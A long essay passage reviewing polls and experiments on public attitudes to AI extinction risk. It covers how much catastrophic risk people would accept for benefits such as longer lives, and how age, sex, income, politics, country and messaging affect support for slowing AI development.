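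If people believe the risk is that high, self-interest alone could explain much of the support for a slower pace. In Bostrom's timing model, with the actual global death rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, someone who puts the initial risk at 15% does best to wait about eight years, while someone who puts it at 1% does best to launch at once. A person can therefore want AI to slow down because she accepts the life-expectancy calculation.

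The 2023 data offer some support for this. People who expected extinction within fifty years were more likely than others to favour a pause, and those who expected AI to do more good than harm were especially likely to oppose one. But we cannot determine from the survey which belief came first. Someone who dislikes AI for other reasons may both exaggerate its dangers and oppose its development.

### Worry and priorities

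People are more likely to express worry when a pollster suggests something to worry about. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI might threaten human survival. "Concerned" is ambiguous, though. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand might say they are very concerned because the outcome would be terrible, or not concerned because it is unlikely.

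In April 2023, YouGov found that 46% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. In a Rethink Priorities poll the same month, 72% said they worried little or not at all about the negative effects of AI in their daily lives. Most people who say they are concerned about extinction probably don't think about it much from day to day.

When YouGov asked about technology in general, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, including 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans, according to its *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*. When it asked about AI, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned, according to its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Since AI is a technology, anyone who worries that AI will end humanity should also worry that a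 technology will. The surveys took place at different times, but naming AI probably makes the danger easier to imagine.

Even people who think AI is likely to cause human extinction rarely make it their priority. In The Argument's poll of 29 May to 3 June 2026, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely left AI out of their top two, and this group made up a quarter of all voters.

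The title of Jain's piece says these voters "don't care", but they might have other reasons for not voting on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten people trusted neither party on AI. A voter who fears AI but sees no difference between the candidates on it may sensibly vote on the cost of her insulin instead. She may also expect an AI catastrophe to come much later than her next hospital bill.

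When pollsters ask people to compare harms from AI, people usually worry more about familiar ones. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that voters lean towards worrying more about economic disruption than loss of control. In Minderoo's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026), 2,010 Australians rated the importance of ten issues, and 68% called AI very or moderately important, compared with 87% for digital privacy and 83% for the future of employment.

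The share of people who name a given extinction risk depends heavily on how many risks they can choose. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked people to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction from a list. Nuclear war got 42%, a pandemic 8% and AI 4%. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 American citizens could choose up to three causes. Nuclear war got 55% and a pandemic 26%. The pandemic figure was probably higher because many people had always ranked a pandemic second or third, since fear of pandemics is unlikely to have tripled as Covid receded. AI's 4% in 2023 may also have left out people who ranked AI second or third.

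A list also suggests concerns that people might not have raised themselves. In open-ended interviews about AI in Britain, YouGov found that 32% of people brought up misuse and online harms, such as fraud and deepfakes, and 26% brought up ethics, fairness and social effects. Someone who mentions fraud unprompted might also tick "human extinction" on a list, but the topic she chose herself is a better guide to what concerns her.

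### The highest risk people would accept

None of these polls asked people for the highest chance of catastrophe they would accept in return for the benefits of AI, so none measures a risk threshold. Nor can a threshold be reliably inferred from the other answers. In Politico's American sample, for example, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity and 48% chose a pause, so at least 15% saw such a risk and did not choose a pause. But that 15% could all be among the 22% who were undecided.

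Support for a pause is just as hard to interpret. Someone who wants a pause might refuse any risk at all, or might accept a 10% risk but believe the present risk is 30%. The first person would disagree with an accelerationist about values, and the second about facts. To distinguish these two positions, a pollster would have to state the chance of catastrophe and the benefit, offer a delay as an alternative, and vary the numbers until people changed their minds. Even then, some people would say they accept zero risk as a protest.

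### Old and young

The life-expectancy calculation predicts that older people will be keener on speed, because they are less likely to survive a delay. The newest data fit this weakly. In the AP-NORC poll, 70% of people under 30 said AI is developing too fast, compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over (Pointer 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). Younger voters were also among the groups most in favour of caution in the Fox News poll of December 2025.

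Earlier polls found the opposite. In April 2023, the oldest people in Rethink Priorities' survey were the most supportive of a pause. The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023) reports a Quinnipiac poll from the following month in which Americans generally saw AI as a threat, except for the youngest. As late as May 2025, 91% of baby boomers in the Axios Harris poll preferred slower and more careful development, compared with 74% of Generation Z and 63% of millennials.

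Life expectancy cannot explain the reversal between 2025 and 2026, because older people's life expectancy did not change suddenly in that time. Differences between the questions may explain part of it, but young people have also changed their minds. Pew Research Center's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) reports that their excitement has fallen as their worry has grown, and Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) connects their wariness with fear for their jobs. Gallup (2026) also found that attitudes to AI had cooled most among young adults, including attitudes to its effect on jobs. Graduates who can't find work have an obvious reason to think AI is moving too fast, regardless of their views on ageing.

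Age makes little difference in other polls. CBS News found in September 2026 that views on AI did not closely follow age. A Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults in March found that 80% were concerned about AI. Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction* (2026) describes this concern as consistent across age groups.

Most older people therefore don't behave as the model implies they should, perhaps because they don't believe AI will cure ageing. In the April 2023 survey, older people were much more doubtful than younger ones that AI would ever become more intelligent than humans. A woman of 75 who thinks AI will never outdo a good doctor has no reason to expect it to cure ageing, so she has little reason to want it developed quickly.

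Fear of extinction doesn't explain older people's caution in that survey either, since they thought extinction less likely than younger people did. A fair test of the prediction would compare old and young people who agree about what AI will be able to do, and would also need to record their health. None of these breakdowns separates the sick from the healthy, so they can't show whether people with a serious illness want AI sooner.

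### Sex, income, religion and politics

Women are more cautious than men. In April 2023, about one and a half times as many men as women opposed a pause in AI development, although women were more doubtful that AI would surpass human intelligence. In the British survey by Theos and the Faraday Institute, men were about twice as likely as women to want to live forever. Perhaps some men are more willing to hurry because they care more about living forever, but no one has shown that the two differences have the same cause.

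Bostrom's model suggests that poorer people should favour an earlier launch. Yet in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), people on lower incomes tended to see AI as a threat, while those on higher incomes tended to see it as a benefit. TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* reports that 55% of households with incomes of $50,000 or less worried that AI would replace their jobs. A cleaner might expect to lose her wages in the first year of an AI boom and to get a treatment for ageing long after her employer does.

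There is little evidence on how religion relates to concern about AI. Clearer Thinking, which studies reasoning and decision-making, found that being spiritual and being a woman each predicted slightly more concern. Demographic traits together explained 8% of the variation in concern. Spirituality is also only a rough measure of religion, since someone can be spiritual without belonging to a church.

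Political differences have grown. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities found no link between party and support for a pause. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The change seems to have come from the left. In YouGov's polls, concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, but barely changed among conservatives (45% to 44%). President Trump opposes a slowdown, so some of this difference may reflect loyalty to him or dislike of him more than views on risk or long life.

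### Other countries

Support for a pause was similar across the six countries in Politico's poll, but people disagreed about competition. In Britain and Canada, 53% would let their country fall behind in AI for the sake of safety. Almost half of Trump voters said the United States should not fall behind even if that meant taking risks. People in Britain and Canada may find falling behind easier to accept because their countries were unlikely to lead in AI anyway.

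In King's College London's *AI and the future of work* (2026), which polled 2,000 British people aged 16 and over in April, 41% said they were afraid of AI and only 24% thought it was positive for humanity. But all the countries in these polls are rich and Western, and most of the people who would share the risk live elsewhere. Häggström demands the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, which would depend mainly on people whom none of these pollsters questioned.

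### AI researchers and longtermists

In 2023, researchers, company leaders and other public figures signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities polled the US public on the same statement that June and estimated that 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed. People aged 18 to 24 were the least favourable, though most of them still agreed. The signatories were self-selected, so their signatures do not show what share of AI researchers would have agreed.

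Rethink Priorities compared the public's estimates of the risk with figures that Scott Alexander had collected. The median in a survey of AI researchers was around 5% to 10%, lower than the public's 15%. Individual estimates ranged from 2% for Scott Aaronson to more than 90% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development. The comparison is rough because these people had not all answered the same question. But ordinary Americans do not appear to take the danger less seriously than researchers do, at least when asked for a number.

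MacAskill, the best-known longtermist on the list, put the risk of catastrophe at 3%, a fifth of the median American's estimate. His longtermism can still make AI risk one of his highest priorities, while the median American votes on other issues.

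## Experiments on what changes support for a risky AI programme

A poll can record what people want without showing why. An experiment can help, because researchers change one thing that some participants read and see whether their answers differ from everyone else's. But support can change because people revise their beliefs about the facts or because their values change. A woman who turns against a programme after a news story persuades her that the risk is 10%, not 5%, may still be willing to accept a 5% risk. Barnett's claim is about people's values, so the most useful studies state the odds and the benefits and ask people to choose.

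### The gamble itself

Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that half of the 933 people in his team's 2025 Australian survey would not accept even a 1% catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. The median acceptable risk for these benefits was therefore about 1% at most.

That is far stricter than a life-expectancy calculation implies. Someone with 40 years left who gained another 20 at a 1% risk would live 59.4 years on average, and in Bostrom's simple model she should accept any risk below 33%. Discounting at 3% lowers this to 16%. If she would otherwise die at 83 and wants to reach only 90, like the median American in Pew's survey, she values only seven of the extra years. At the same discount rate, she should still accept a risk of up to about 8%, even if she doesn't care about the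 climate.

The result gives some support to Häggström's guess that the average person would refuse a 1% risk, though he had a life of 1,000 years in mind. It doesn't show whether people refused because they doubted the benefits or because they objected to the risk. "Catastrophic" is also vague. If people imagined a disaster that killed a few million, they were refusing a much milder gamble than Bostrom's. Noetel, who argues in the article for stricter regulation, does not report what people would accept at other odds or for other benefits.

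His team also found that 80% of respondents would support a ten-year delay to cut the catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%, and that a majority would support even a 50-year delay. The table gives the chance that a person lives past a successful launch, based on the same rough death rates as the earlier examples. The calculations assume that a catastrophe would kill everyone and that both delays cut the risk to 0.5%.

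| Age now | Launch now at 5% | Launch in 10 years at 0.5% | Launch in 50 years at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 95% | 98% | 54% |
| 50 | 95% | 93% | 3% |
| 70 | 95% | 70% | Almost none |

A person who wanted only to live past a successful launch should prefer the ten-year delay if she is younger than about 46. Roughly half of Australian adults are, so this motive could explain about 50% support, but not 80%. It can't explain any of the support for a 50-year delay, because even an 18-year-old has more than a one in ten chance of dying in that time. Many respondents must have cared about something else, or expected so little from AI, such as only better search engines, that they would lose very little by waiting until 2075.

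People seem not to have taken the numbers literally. In the same survey, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where a passenger has about a 1 in 30 million chance of dying on a flight. A 1% risk is 300,000 times as high. If everyone who did not refuse the 1% gamble would have accepted it, at least 44% of the sample accepted it while also wanting AI to be as safe as a plane. They may have been thinking of everyday products when they answered the safety question and weighing benefits against risk when they considered the gamble. A better test would offer different groups the same benefits at a risk of 1%, 5% or 20%. If acceptance hardly fell as the risk rose, researchers would learn how people feel about AI but very little about the most risk they would accept.

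Economists estimate the price people put on such risks from everyday choices, such as the extra pay that workers want for dangerous jobs. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. At the same rate, and with a 3% discount rate, 20 more years for someone with 40 left would be worth nearly $2 million. The Australians who refused the bargain turned down something worth about 19 times the usual price of the risk, even without counting any benefit to the climate. But workers choose their jobs, and the risks they run are usually far smaller than 1%, so the usual price may be too low for a risk that someone else imposes.

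Jones also finds that in most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk would be worthwhile even without counting the benefits to future generations, so voters wouldn't need to be longtermists to support it.

Some people may object to AI whatever its benefits. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of the potential benefits, and 46.2% disagreed that humanity should not have the power to create it. This is unusually direct evidence about values, because no benefit should win over someone who agrees with the first claim. But that claim doesn't mention danger, so people who rejected it have accepted AI in principle without accepting any particular risk.

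### Safety and innovation in seven countries

No published experiment seems to vary the risk, the benefit, the delay and the control of the AI together. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a suitable method for a related question. In December 2025, they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal put safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or technology companies, and applied nationally or internationally. By varying these features across many pairs, they could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

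Participants in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time and the others 44%, a difference of 12 percentage points. Each of the other features made a difference of only about three points. These figures are not shares of voters, but they suggest a milder preference than polls in which more than 70% of Americans chose caution. Those polls set safety against falling behind other countries or making mistakes, while the experiment's participants weighed it against innovation after reading a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks.

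The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and modest in India. In China, the difference was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. Over a third of the world's people live in India and China, so anyone who wants the consent of most of humanity, as Häggström does, should be careful about assuming that the rest of the world is as cautious as the West.

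The experiment mainly measures how much weight people give to safety, because the researchers did not try to change anyone's beliefs. People gave safety more weight if they thought AI risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally, but left-wing and right-wing people did not differ. Perhaps people disagree mainly about how large the danger is, and would want similar things if they agreed on that. But the researchers did not assign beliefs about AI at random, so people who worry about AI may also differ from others in their values.

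Well-educated people with high incomes and managerial or professional jobs gave safety less priority than others. The people who run AI companies and government programmes mostly belong to this group, so they may overestimate how willing everyone else is to go ahead if they judge by their own willingness.

These experiments don't directly test whether people would risk extinction. The proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and war, so a warehouse worker who chose safety may have been thinking about an algorithm that sets her shifts rather than about extinction.

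### Messages about dangers and benefits

Campaigners want to know what would make people act, which is a different question from what risk people would accept. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Participants answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the ones that would do most and least to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting their representative.

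Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and messages about existential risk ranked last. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. People aged 65 and over responded most strongly to messages about children and jobs, even though most of them are retired and their children have grown up.

This method only ranks the messages against each other. Since participants had to pick a best and a worst every time, the weakest theme might still move many people, or the strongest might move hardly anyone. A theme's average can also depend heavily on one message. Most of the poor result for mental health came from an unpopular message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real.

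Even if a message about extinction persuaded nobody, that would not show that people accept the risk. Someone who throws away a leaflet about nuclear war may think war unlikely, doubt that their signature would help, or prefer not to think about death. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death and struggle to relate an AI takeover to their own lives, but acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. Their results do fit the claim that people care most about themselves and those close to them. But a mother who responds most strongly to warnings about her children is unlikely to support a programme that risks their lives.

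Alexander and Herd advised campaigners to stress that AI could kill people soon. Trippenbach and colleagues would start with concerns about jobs and children instead, hoping that safety tests and audits introduced to address those concerns would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If this strategy worked, support for restricting AI could grow without anyone weighing extinction against a longer life.

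Neuroscience News describes experiments in which researchers in Zurich showed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain different accounts of AI. Accounts of a future catastrophe made people more concerned about that danger, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and disinformation, which still worried them more. The change in concern probably reflects what people believed about the dangers, and it doesn't show how much risk they would accept in exchange for a benefit.

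News of benefits can also change opinion. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment that presented AI's environmental effects to 2,142 Americans as either positive or negative. The positive version made people more optimistic about those effects, more supportive of subsidies for AI technology and less supportive of regulation. The most likely explanation is that people changed their minds about the facts but kept the same values.

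There seems to be no comparable experiment on medical benefits, though supporters of faster AI development might hope that credible news of a cure for Alzheimer's disease would have the same effect. Although the participants became less keen on regulation, nobody asked them to accept a chance of catastrophe in return for a cleaner environment.

### Before and after a talk at Harvard

Most of these experiments used short texts, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured the effect of a longer argument. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes in March 2026. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then discussed the argument with him and raised objections for about 35 minutes, before the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match survey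 answers from before and after the event for 89 of them.

The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. The median rose from about 50% to about 70%, but this overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges of probability and the median moved up by only one.

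| Prior familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Did not change it | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers' estimates changed the most, although before the event they were similar to everyone else's. Perhaps the others had already heard most of what Soares said. The fall among experts comes from just two people.

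The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. This audience was unusual, since people who attend a talk about human extinction tend to be worried already. In a 2024 survey, only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement.

There was also no control group, such as people who had attended a lecture on another subject. Some of the audience may have given the answers they thought the speaker wanted, even though the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people completed the first survey but not the second. If people who found the talk unconvincing were more likely to leave without answering, the results exaggerate its effect. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study.

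The event seems to have changed what people believed about the danger, but nobody asked them what risk they would accept. Suppose the talk raises a woman's estimate of the risk from 50% to 70%. She would oppose a launch both before and after the talk if the most risk she would accept were 5%, and support it both times if her threshold were 97%, as in Bostrom's simplest model. The talk would change her decision only if her threshold were between 50% and 70%. The rise in priority is harder to interpret, since people may give a problem more priority because they think it is more likely or because they care about it more.

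### Rivalry with China

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a January 2019 report by the AI policy research group GovAI, describes an experiment on whether competition with China changes what people support. All participants read that an AI arms race was beginning. Some then read a short article in which a national security official urged the United States to stay ahead. Others read a warning that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk. Another group read a similar warning with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

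Participants then rated two policies: investing more in military AI, even if that made the arms race worse, and cooperating with China, even if the United States had to give up some of its advantages. The official's appeal had little effect on the ratings. The article with Musk's quotation reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, but the one with Hawking's had little effect, so the result may have depended on the messenger or on chance. If the warning did reduce support, it probably made war seem more likely or easier to imagine rather than changing people's values.

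Agreement with one policy was almost unrelated to agreement with the other, so participants did not treat them as alternatives. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) has a similar problem. Of the 2,000 people surveyed, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or more out of ten. RAND concluded that the public broadly shares the government's view of AI as a race, but it did not ask what people would give up to win.

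Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that in April 2026 a majority of American voters preferred stricter rules for AI even if China might take the lead. Republicans were less keen on regulation than other voters, but more of them supported it than opposed it.

However, losing the lead is a milder prospect than China launching a dangerous superintelligence first. The same voters might support an American programme if they expected China to do so. They would have changed their minds about what happens if their country waits, while still accepting the same level of danger.

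### Trust and control

Distrust of AI companies is common. Only 23% of the Australians in Noetel's survey trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a five-country survey in which 42% of respondents thought developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology companies and support for regulating AI, and trust in government made no clear difference either. Perhaps people want rules for any powerful technology, even when they trust the companies that develop it.

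People in different countries disagree about who should regulate AI. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, Chinese, German, British and American participants preferred government authority to self-regulation by companies. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Wanting the government to regulate AI is also different from wanting it to build AI. GovAI (2019) found that Americans put the most trust in the military and universities to build AI, and trusted technology companies more than the government.

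Better control can also make a programme safer. The AI Policy Institute found in June 2026 that 86% of likely American voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. Someone who believed such a switch would work might support a programme she had previously opposed, because she would think a catastrophe less likely.

Whether anyone has the right to impose the remaining risk is a question of values. To study it, researchers could tell all participants that the risk was 5% and vary only who made the decision, such as a company, an elected government or the voters in a referendum. If support was higher with a referendum, people would probably be giving weight to consent itself. But the researchers would have to check that participants believed the 5% figure no matter who decided.
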